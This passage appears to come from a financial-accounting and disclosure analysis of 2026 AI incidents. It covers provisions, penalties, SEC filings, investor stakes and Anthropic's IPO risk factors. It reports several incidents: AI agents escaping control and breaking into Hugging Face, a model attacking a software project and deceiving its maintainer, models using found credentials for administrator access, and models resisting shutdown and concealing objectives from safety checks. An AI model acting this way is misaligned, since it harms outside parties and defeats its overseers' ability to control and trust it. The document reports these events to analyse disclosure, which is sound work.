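Zillow's write-down and Cruise's restructuring add up to about $804 million. The known payments to people harmed in the AI cases are at most $12 million to the pedestrian in San Francisco and C$812 to Moffatt. Leaving out Tesla's undisclosed accrual, the victims' share of the total is about 1.5 per cent:

$12 million ÷ ($804 million + $12 million) ≈ 1.5%

If Tesla eventually has to pay the whole verdict, the share rises to 24 per cent:

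($12 million + $243 million) ÷ ($804 million + $12 million + $243 million) ≈ 24%

These four well-known cases aren't a representative sample, and companies settle many claims for undisclosed amounts. Including Zillow also lowers the figure, because its mistake didn't injure anyone and, if anything, benefited the homeowners who sold to it. Still, an investor who looked only at provisions and contingent liabilities would have missed most of the cost.

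At Anthropic and Volkswagen, far more of the cost came from obligations to people outside the company. Each company had done the same thing to a large, identifiable group of people, which gave them all much the same legal claim. A coding agent that corrupts the files of 10,000 customers under one standard contract would create liabilities in much the same way as Volkswagen's cars did. If a robotaxi injures one person, the main loss is more likely to be the owner's permit and business plan.

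## How would the 2026 incidents at AI laboratories be accounted for?

In 2026, AI agents attacked other organizations' computer systems, and several US states sued OpenAI over its agents or its chatbot. OpenAI has published no accounts for the year, so outsiders can analyze what accounting rules would require but can't check what the company recorded.

OpenAI's 2025 figures reached the public through a leak. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports revenue of $13.07 billion, an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of $38.53 billion, based on audited documents that the Financial Times verified. A $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants distorts the net loss, as changes in the value of financing instruments also do at MiniMax and Anthropic. At 0.5 to 1 per cent of revenue, the materiality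 threshold is $65 million to $131 million. Revenue more than tripled in 2025, so the threshold for 2026 is probably higher.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

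The attack was a past event that harmed another company. It left OpenAI with a present obligation only if the law makes a developer pay for damage done by agents it is testing. Hugging Face is the most obvious claimant, because it had to investigate the intrusion and repair its systems. But even if that work cost $20 million, the amount would be only 0.15 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so OpenAI would be unlikely to treat it as material by size.

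The incident probably cost OpenAI more in other ways. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI can't record a provision for these costs because it has no obligation to anyone else to carry out the overhaul.

In August a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI about the attack. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A subpoena demands information rather than payment, so it doesn't create a liability for a penalty, but it does make it harder to call the chance of one remote. US GAAP might have let OpenAI not disclose a possible claim if the states were unaware of it, but OpenAI couldn't treat them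 as unaware after August.

Some people affected by OpenAI's agents may still not know it. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. California describes only some of the 80-plus incidents as attacks on outsiders. If an agent damaged a system and the owner still doesn't know the cause, OpenAI could leave the owner's possible claim out of its notes unless it thought a claim was probable.

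### What California's lawsuit could cost

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning an unlawful interference with the public's rights. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

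The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants, OpenAI Group PBC and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation.

| If one violation is | Number | Penalty for one defendant | Penalty for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An action in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
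| A misled user, at one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users | 900,000 | $2.25 billion | $4.5 billion |

The highest figure is more than 11,000 times the lowest. The court might choose a different count, and judges can set a lower penalty per violation. But a large total is possible. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. About 52,000 violations by a single defendant, penalized at the full rate, would reach OpenAI's $131 million threshold.

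California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it complains of. Those profits are hard to measure at a loss-making company, though a court could look at the profit from a single product. On the nuisance claim, the court could order OpenAI to test its models differently, which would be a future operating cost, or to pay for removing the danger, which would be a liability. In 2019, three paint makers settled a Californian nuisance case over lead paint for $305 million.

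OpenAI would have trouble passing any of the penalty on to an insurer, because California law bars insurance cover for these penalties when the attorney general brings the case.

Under either set of rules, OpenAI's accounts for December 2026 would most likely disclose the complaint in a note without recording a provision. By then its lawyers will have had the complaint for about six weeks. They know the company has admitted losing control of its agents, but they don't know whether a court will accept that careless testing is a public nuisance or that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances. Leaving out the note would be hard to defend, because the possible penalties are large and the case concerns how OpenAI develops its main product.

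The treatment would change as the case progressed:

| Stage | Under IFRS | Under US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, July | Provision for Hugging Face's costs if OpenAI probably owes them and they are material | The same, with a higher bar for "probable" |
| Letter and subpoena, August | Note on possible penalties unless payment is remote | Note if a loss is at least reasonably possible |
| Complaint, November | Note, or a provision if OpenAI will probably lose | Note, with a range or a statement that OpenAI can't estimate the loss |
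| Settlement, if there is one | Provision for the agreed sum | Liability for the agreed sum |

### The lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reported. By 16 November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm from its chatbot. According to Boone, they allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and has coached people to kill themselves or to hurt or kill others. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. The company also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

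A family and a state may both sue over the same conversation, but different events may create the two obligations. A bereaved family claims compensation for a death, so OpenAI can't owe it anything before the death. The Florida Attorney General relies partly on a law against deceptive business practices, under which a company may owe a penalty from the day it misleads consumers about safety, even if nobody is hurt. The obligation to the state may therefore belong in an earlier year's accounts than the one to the family. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, four times California's rate. At that maximum, about 13,000 violations would reach $131 million.

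The private suits show how much can depend on whether a company assesses its cases one by one. Suppose OpenAI faced 13 suits, each with a 30 per cent chance of a $10 million award. The expected loss would be $39 million:

13 × 0.30 × $10 million = $39 million

OpenAI will probably win any one of these cases, so if it assesses each separately it records nothing. But if the cases were independent, its chance of winning all 13 would be only about 1 per cent:

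0.70¹³ ≈ 0.01

There is a reasonable argument for treating the suits as a group, as a company does with warranty claims, and recording a provision. However, each family has to prove that the chatbot caused that family's loss, and the 13 deaths are much less alike than warranty claims for the same product.

The cases are also not really independent, because they raise the same legal questions, such as whether a chatbot's maker can be liable for what the chatbot tells a suicidal user. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case against Google and another chatbot company, Character.AI, over a teenager's suicide, which a court allowed to proceed in May 2025. A final ruling against any chatbot developer on such a question could force OpenAI to raise its estimates for all its cases at once.

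The awards could also be much larger than $10 million. A single award as large as the $243 million verdict against Tesla would equal 1.9 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, well above the auditor's range.

### The Claude model that attacked a software project

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

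Without harm, Anthropic almost certainly has nothing to record and no contingent liability to disclose. The maintainer might want payment for lost time, but the sum would be tiny compared with Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Anthropic could also argue that the institute was responsible, since it ran the test with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards.

A safety researcher might find this incident as worrying as the one at Hugging Face, because in both a model attacked outsiders who had nothing to do with the test. The accounting differs because Hugging Face suffered a loss and states demanded money. If the maintainer later discovered damage from July 2026, Anthropic would have to reassess the incident.

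### What happens after the balance sheet date

Companies usually take weeks or months to finish their accounts, and lawsuits can develop during that time. IAS 10, the IASB's standard on events after the reporting period, covers events between the balance sheet date and the day the directors approve the accounts. If an event gives evidence of conditions that existed at the balance sheet date, the company adjusts its figures. If a material event reflects conditions that arose later, the company doesn't adjust its figures but describes the event and, if possible, estimates its financial effect.

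California alleges that OpenAI's agents interfered with other websites in May and June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face in July. Suppose a developer in the same position prepared half-year accounts under IFRS to 30 June, and its directors approved them at the end of August. Any obligation from the May and June incidents would belong in the June figures, even if the developer did not discover the incidents until August. The Hugging Face attack would not change those figures, because it began on 9 July. The developer would describe it in the notes if it was material.

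All these incidents happened before the balance sheet date of 31 December 2026. Suppose OpenAI settled with California for $150 million in February 2027. Under IFRS, if its directors hadn't yet approved the 2026 accounts, the company would charge the $150 million to 2026. If they had approved them in January, it would charge any amount not already recorded to 2027. US GAAP normally gives a similar result, although a company listed in the United States must check for such events until it issues the accounts.

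IAS 10 lists major litigation "arising solely out of events that occurred after the reporting period" among the events that don't change the figures. A family's lawsuit filed in January 2027 over a death in October 2026 doesn't fit this description, so OpenAI would treat it as evidence about an obligation that may have existed since October.

There is one exception, for extreme cases. Accounts normally assume that the company will stay in business. If an accident in January left the directors with no realistic alternative to closing the company, they couldn't prepare the December accounts on that assumption, even though the company was healthy in December.

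### When a company must announce an incident at once

Investors may not see annual accounts until months after an incident, so securities regulators require companies to announce some news sooner. American listed companies do this on Form 8-K. Since 2023 the SEC has required them to use it to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

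OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, six business days after the last action in Hugging Face's logs. Whether that would have been late under the SEC's four-day rule depends partly on when OpenAI discovered the attack. OpenAI claims that it found out only when Hugging Face told it, while California alleges that it had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. The four-day period may therefore start later for a company that monitors its agents badly.

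The rule also poorly fits an attack by a company's agents on another company, because it covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If Hugging Face were listed, the break-in would clearly have been a cybersecurity incident for that company. For OpenAI, the rule better fits a separate allegation in the complaint, that its agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI could have reported the attack on Hugging Face under the form's voluntary heading for other events.

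OpenAI had no duty to file the form for either incident, because it isn't listed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) says the company announced a confidential S-1 on 8 June, but that filing didn't by itself bring OpenAI under the rule. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company has since postponed its listing.

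In the European Union and Hong Kong, the duty to disclose covers more than cyber incidents. A company listed in the EU must publish inside information as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, unpublished information about the company that would probably have a significant effect on its share price. Harm to an outsider counts if investors would react to it. The company can delay publication to protect its legitimate interests if it keeps the information secret and, since June 2026, if the information doesn't contradict its latest public statement on the same matter. A developer that had assured investors its tests were under control would therefore have to announce without delay that its agents had escaped, if the news would move its share price significantly.

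Hong Kong's rule requires MiniMax and Zhipu to disclose inside information as soon as reasonably practicable once an officer knows it, or should have learned it while doing the job. An officer who ignored engineers' reports of a serious escape would have a weak excuse for not disclosing it. But because the test depends on the share price, a large developer could still keep quiet about a dangerous near miss if its directors thought investors wouldn't care.

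Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add a heading for AI incidents to Form 8-K, modelled on its cybersecurity rule. They collected 7,856 AI-related filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, and found that almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results. Their examples of incidents that could qualify include systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require repairs for many customers, and the loss of a model that a company depends on. They argue that the cybersecurity rule has made disclosure faster and more comparable, and that companies adapted to it easily.

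A separate heading would remove the doubt about attacks by a company's own agents. But the proposal still depends on materiality, and by design it measures an incident by its effect on operations, customers or financial results, not by what a model can do. An attack that cost a developer little, or a test that caused no harm, might therefore go unreported. Four days is also a short time to understand a new kind of failure. OpenAI published its own detailed report on the July attack in August, and a company that announced the basic facts within days might later have to correct them.

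The new heading would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, because both were private. Strauss and colleagues also want Congress to reverse a 2012 law that, among other changes, raised the threshold at which a company must generally start public reporting from 500 to 2,000 shareholders of record. Reversing it may matter more than the new heading, since OpenAI was still private when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

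### How an incident reaches SoftBank's accounts

An incident at a private developer can affect the accounts of a listed company that owns shares in the developer. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that reports under IFRS, has agreed to invest $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), citing Reuters. SoftBank had paid $54.6 billion of this by the end of September 2026, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026).

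SoftBank revalues its OpenAI stake every quarter at fair value, the price it could get in an orderly sale, and records any change in profit or loss. At the end of March 2026 it valued the shares at $79.6 billion, of which $45 billion was gain, according to Parameter. The shares made up 21 per cent of the total assets of about $380 billion in SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026).

Suppose that an incident had made buyers willing to pay 5 per cent less for those shares. SoftBank would have lost $4 billion before tax:

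0.05 × $79.6 billion ≈ $4.0 billion

That is slightly more than the $3.7 billion SoftBank lost on power equipment for American data centers between July and September 2026, which helped cause its first quarterly loss in nearly two years (Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026)). It is also far more than SoftBank's 13 per cent share of any likely penalty, which would be about $11 million if OpenAI paid California $88 million. Buyers of OpenAI shares would worry less about a penalty than about slower development, lost customers and new regulation, none of which OpenAI could record as a provision.

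Microsoft's accounts would show the same incident differently. Rijo puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 per cent in October 2025. Microsoft reports under US GAAP and uses the equity method, so it includes its share of OpenAI's profits and losses in its own results. If OpenAI recorded a $200 million liability, Microsoft would include about $54 million of the cost before tax. SoftBank would record any resulting change in the value of its OpenAI shares rather than a fixed proportion of the liability, and it might have to do so before OpenAI recorded anything.

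Fair value is less reliable here because OpenAI's shares have no daily market price. SoftBank has to estimate what buyers would pay, using evidence such as recent funding rounds and financial forecasts. It must also describe the important assumptions that aren't based on market data. The estimate at 30 September should reflect the July attack and the August subpoena, which buyers already knew about. California didn't sue until November, so the estimate should reflect its lawsuit only as a possibility that buyers could foresee. Under IAS 10, a fall in an investment's value after the balance sheet date doesn't change the recorded figure.

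By December 2026 OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes. On a 13 per cent stake, the difference is $19.5 billion:

0.13 × ($1.4 trillion − $1.25 trillion) = $19.5 billion

SoftBank wouldn't necessarily record a loss of that size, because the higher figure was OpenAI's target, not SoftBank's valuation. The cut also doesn't show what the attack cost. According to Reuters, as relayed by 凤凰网, investors were already worried about the returns on AI, and the Democrats' victory in November's elections had raised expectations of regulation. Even if SoftBank did write down its stake, its investors would see a single change in value that combined all these causes.

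## What do AI companies tell investors about safety risk?

Developers' accounts will probably show no separate figure for most of the 2026 incidents. Investors are more likely to read about them in the risk narrative, outside the financial statements. The warnings there are hard to interpret because companies have strong legal reasons to write them whether or not they are worried.

### What the rules ask for

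In the United States, Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. It covers prospectuses and annual reports, and most companies must also report material changes every quarter. The company must put each risk under its own heading and explain concisely how the risk could affect it. The SEC discourages warnings that any company could make, and since 2020 has required companies to put them at the end of the section. If the risk factors run past 15 pages, the company must summarize the main ones in two pages or fewer. Item 105 doesn't require companies to give a probability or an amount for a risk, or to explain what they are doing about it.

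Hong Kong law requires a prospectus to contain enough information for a reasonable person to form a "valid and justifiable opinion" of the shares and the company's finances. The stock exchange also requires the information to be accurate, complete in all material respects and not misleading. Under its guidance, warnings should be specific and should not include reassuring language that weakens them. Once listed, a company such as MiniMax must describe in each annual report the principal risks and uncertainties it faces.

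The IASB has guidance on management commentary, the report in which managers explain the company's results and prospects. The guidance is voluntary unless a national regulator makes it compulsory. The IASB revised it in June 2025 for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, though companies may use the new version earlier. A company that follows the guidance focuses on its key risks and explains how exposed it is to them, how its managers deal with them, and how well this is working.

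Suppose a developer fears that its model could help somebody make a biological weapon. In an American risk factor, it could describe only the danger and the possible damage to its business. Under the IASB's guidance, it would also have to explain which products were exposed, what it was doing to block requests for such help, and whether it was making progress.

### Why companies warn about so much

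Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material false statement in a registration statement, or over a material omission that makes it misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

The sums can be enormous. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Suppose the shares fell to $63 because of a danger that the company should have disclosed. The law measures the loss from the offer price at most, so even somebody who had paid more on the stock market could claim only $20 a share. Across the whole offering, the claims could reach $19.6 billion:

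($20 ÷ $83) × $81.3 billion ≈ $19.6 billion

Anthropic could reduce this by proving that other news had caused part of the fall.

An extra warning takes a lawyer a few hours to write. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of defeating a $5 billion claim, it is worth $5 million to the company. Lawyers also tend to start from other companies' recent filings and have little reason to delete anything.

Warnings can also protect optimistic statements. A 1995 law shields many forecasts from lawsuits if the company includes meaningful warnings with them. The law doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts apply a similar doctrine of their own to prospectuses. Both protections are stronger when the warnings are specific.

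Long lists of risks are normal in IPO filings, as Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies public offerings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, so the length of a risk section is a poor guide to how dangerous the product is.

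### When the danger has already arrived

American courts have held that a company can mislead investors if its risk warnings describe something as a possibility when it has already happened.

In March 2018 Google discovered a fault in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. According to investors who later sued, executives received an internal memo warning that disclosing the fault would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already told investors that privacy failures could harm its business, and in April and July it said its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the fault that October. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the investors' case to go ahead because warning that something might happen could mislead investors if it already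 had. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

In 2023 the Ninth Circuit went further in a case against Facebook. Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that a security failure could lead to the misuse of users' data, but the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of them. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business. The court held that the warning could still be misleading, because it presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the question, so the ruling still applies in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. The Sixth Circuit took a different view in an unpublished 2015 ruling about the restaurant company Yum! Brands. It treated risk factors as statements about the future,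 which readers shouldn't take as an account of the past.

For AI developers, the Facebook ruling matters most after a near miss. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into another company's network during a test, but nobody sues and the accounts are unaffected. If the developer then warns investors only that its agents "could" gain access to outside systems, it takes the same risk as Facebook did. It doesn't have to list every small incident, because the misleading statement must still be material. (In both cases the court decided only that the investors had alleged enough to continue.)

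### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the most famous passage at length. In that passage, Anthropic reports only that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", among others, that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

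Elsewhere Anthropic describes things that it has observed, often alongside a warning about what might follow.

| Subject | What Anthropic reports as fact | What it says could happen | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Its most capable models have shown abilities that could help somebody develop chemical or biological weapons | Misuse in biology could do more harm than AI-assisted cyberattacks have done | ABC News, Nolan |
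| Safeguards | People have got around them | People may do so again | ABC News |
| Outside systems | Four of its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests | AI systems could act harmfully "independently and at scale" | Mills, ABC News |
| Resisting control | AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and some have tried to resist being shut down | AI could try to manipulate people | Mills |
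| Measuring alignment | Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques | Its ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Nolan |
| Internal use | Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research | Misaligned models could end up "operating outside of our intended controls" | Nolan |

The account of the four models most resembles a report of a safety incident. Mills writes that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

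Anthropic disclosed these break-ins, and so avoided the mistake that Alphabet's investors complained of. But it still phrases its warning about models operating outside intended controls as a possibility, and an investor might argue that a model with administrator access to a stranger's computer was already outside those controls. Anthropic could answer that the warning concerns models doing Anthropic's own engineering and research, and that it had described the break-ins elsewhere in the same document. That would be a good answer unless something similar had already happened in its internal work.

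The statement about measuring alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what its developer intends) is more unusual. Anthropic reports that its models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives or behavior, and warns that its measurements may get worse as a result. This affects how much investors can rely on its other statements. For example, its finding of no evidence that four models pursued hidden goals is less reassuring if models are getting better at hiding them. In an earlier draft in September, Anthropic had already written that models' unexpected behavior and their awareness of being monitored made their safety difficult to assess, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

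Anthropic also warns about a conflict within its own business. It needs the most capable models to compete, but those capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and test safeguards. And an accident could hurt it even if its own models were not involved. Anthropic expects that a serious incident at any leading developer could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation, Ortutay reports. (It also doubts that insurers could cover a catastrophe.)

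### What changed before the shares were sold

On 2 November Anthropic filed its first amendment, which added third-quarter results and a new safety warning. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that "we may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and reaching it could trigger extra safety rules.

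This is among the most useful sentences in the risk factors because it refers to a defined threshold, rests on the company's internal estimates, and suggests that the company could cross the threshold soon. It could therefore go out of date quickly. If Anthropic had already concluded before it sold the shares that it had crossed the threshold, "may imminently" would have been the kind of wording that got Facebook into trouble. There is no public evidence that Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

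Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors on 10 November at an expected price of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 17 November, kept that range and confirmed that Nasdaq had approved the listing. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the final price was $83 and that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion.

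The warnings clearly didn't deter investors, but they could still be material. The press had reported the most alarming ones in September, so buyers had probably taken them into account before trading began.

Anthropic now has to keep its warnings up to date. Its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027, and it will have to decide then whether any of the events it warned could happen have happened.

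### Does Anthropic play the danger down?

Many journalists found the risk factors astonishingly frank, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disagreed. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, so it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

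The phrase "Concerns have been raised" in Anthropic's prospectus does not tell readers who is concerned, how many of them there are, or whether the company's leaders agree. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, which a reader would hardly guess from that sentence alone. Before the prospectus came out, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a parody in which a developer warns that its own products might "precipitate the collapse of civilization". The parody is blunter than Anthropic's wording because it identifies the company's products as the cause.

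The criticism applies less to the rest of the risk factors. Anthropic says that its models have shown weapons-related abilities and admits that people have defeated its safeguards. These statements are less dramatic than a warning of extinction, but they are easier to check and more embarrassing for the company.

The State of AI, a website, suggested that Anthropic might face more legal risk from understating the danger of AI than from stating it, because its alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, had publicly contradicted any milder account. Hubinger estimates a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI could kill humanity within a decade.

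A lawsuit on this basis would probably be weak. In *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a company's statement of opinion isn't misleading merely because it omits a fact that weighs against the opinion. The Court gave the example of one junior lawyer who doubts that a practice is legal when six senior colleagues have approved it. Hubinger, by contrast, is senior, and Amodei's own estimate is no lower than Hubinger's. But both men had already published their views, so investors could take them into account. Readers can also see from the words "within our organization" that some of the people who are worried work at Anthropic, which may well be why the phrase is there.

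Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to anyone other than investors. He wants AI developers to publish a second prospectus for the public. His criticism is really of Item 105, which requires companies to disclose only the risks to an investment.

### SpaceX, OpenAI and the Chinese developers

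SpaceX, xAI's owner, raised $75 billion in its own offering in June 2026. Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors in a document of more than 250 pages. That is at most about 15 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for Anthropic, and those pages also cover rockets and satellites. AI is only part of SpaceX's business, so a failure at xAI would threaten a smaller share of what its investors own than a failure at Anthropic, which has no other business. The lower percentage therefore doesn't mean that xAI's models are safer.

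OpenAI has not published its risk factors because its draft registration statement is still confidential. A company that submits a confidential draft must make its registration statement public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic waited exactly 15 days, from 26 October to 10 November. Before they are asked to buy, investors may therefore have only a couple of weeks to read how OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face, which it could hardly present as a hypothetical risk.

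Zhipu and MiniMax, the two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, both faced serious commercial risks, but neither risk came from a model that escaped control or injured somebody. The US government had put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts the company's access to American technology, and Zhipu disclosed this to investors as something that had already happened. Hollywood studios were already suing MiniMax.

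Their disclosures would be hard to compare with Anthropic's even if their models were equally dangerous, because neither Hong Kong's rules nor Item 105 requires a standard list of incidents or test results. If one developer reports four break-ins and another reports none, the second may have safer models, weaker monitoring or lawyers who are more cautious about disclosure.

### How ordinary companies describe AI risk

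Warnings about AI have spread well beyond the companies that build it. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies filed with the SEC across five years. The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to more than 43 per cent in the 2024 filings. They most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, such as new regulation or a rival that uses AI better. Companies also paid growing attention to cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI, but many wrote in general terms or gave little detail about what they were doing to address the risks.

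The rise was even faster among the largest companies. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72 per cent of companies in that index disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2023. The most common was damage to reputation, which 38 per cent mentioned, followed by cybersecurity, at 20 per cent.

These figures don't measure how many companies face an AI safety risk, because they include both a bank that worries about falling behind its competitors and a hospital group whose diagnostic software might miss a cancer. The sixfold rise in two years came from large companies adopting more AI, investors asking more questions, and lawyers having more examples to copy, rather than from AI becoming six times as dangerous to those companies.

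### Real concern or legal protection?

Disclosing a risk factor can be read as admitting that the risk is material. Item 105 covers only material risks, so a company that lists one is formally telling investors that it matters to them, in a document that the company has signed and can be sued over. On this reading, Anthropic's prospectus is strong evidence that a leading developer considers AI safety risk financially material.

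The other reading is that the lawyers listed everything that might one day appear in a legal complaint. Adding a warning takes so little effort that the list will include many risks the company's managers rarely think about. In an interview with Ortutay, Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research praised American markets for making companies set out their risks "in a very clear way", though a list that runs to 93 pages is not obviously clear.

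Anthropic also has a commercial motive. It markets itself to businesses as the careful developer, and some investors see a warning about how powerful AI could become as a reason to buy the shares.

Both readings can be true of the same document, so it makes more sense to judge each warning separately. One useful test is whether a competitor could copy the sentence and change only the name. Any AI developer could write that advanced AI might pose existential risks, and many probably will after Anthropic's offering, so that sentence is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe about their own company. A competitor couldn't copy the description of the model that found a password and used it to take over a stranger's system, because it reports a particular event. A competitor also couldn't copy the sentence about the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic added only a week after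 publishing the first version.

A company's spending is even better evidence. Managers who delay a profitable model, pay for more testing or accept stricter terms from an insurer are giving up money because of the risk. Investors have much less reason to believe a developer that warns of catastrophe for 93 pages but changes nothing in its budget.

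## Does AI safety fall under the IFRS sustainability standard?

IFRS S1, the ISSB's general sustainability standard, requires companies to measure the risks it covers and explain what they are doing about them, whereas a prospectus can warn of a danger without doing either. The standard doesn't mention AI, so a developer has to decide whether AI safety is one of those risks.

### What a company has to report

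The ISSB's *IFRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* (2023) covers all sustainability-related risks that could reasonably be expected to affect a company's prospects. "Prospects" means its cash flows, its access to finance and its cost of capital over the short, medium or long term. The company defines those periods itself and explains how they fit its planning. It then discloses the material information about each risk it has identified, using the same materiality test as for IFRS accounts.

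The disclosures come under four headings. Suppose a developer fears that its coding agents will break into other companies' systems. Under governance, it would name the directors who oversee this risk and say how often they hear about it. Under strategy, it would describe how break-ins could affect its business and finances, and any trade-offs it considered, such as delaying a release. Under risk management, it would explain how it finds, ranks and monitors these risks. Under metrics and targets, it would give the figures it uses to track them, such as the number of escapes per thousand test runs.

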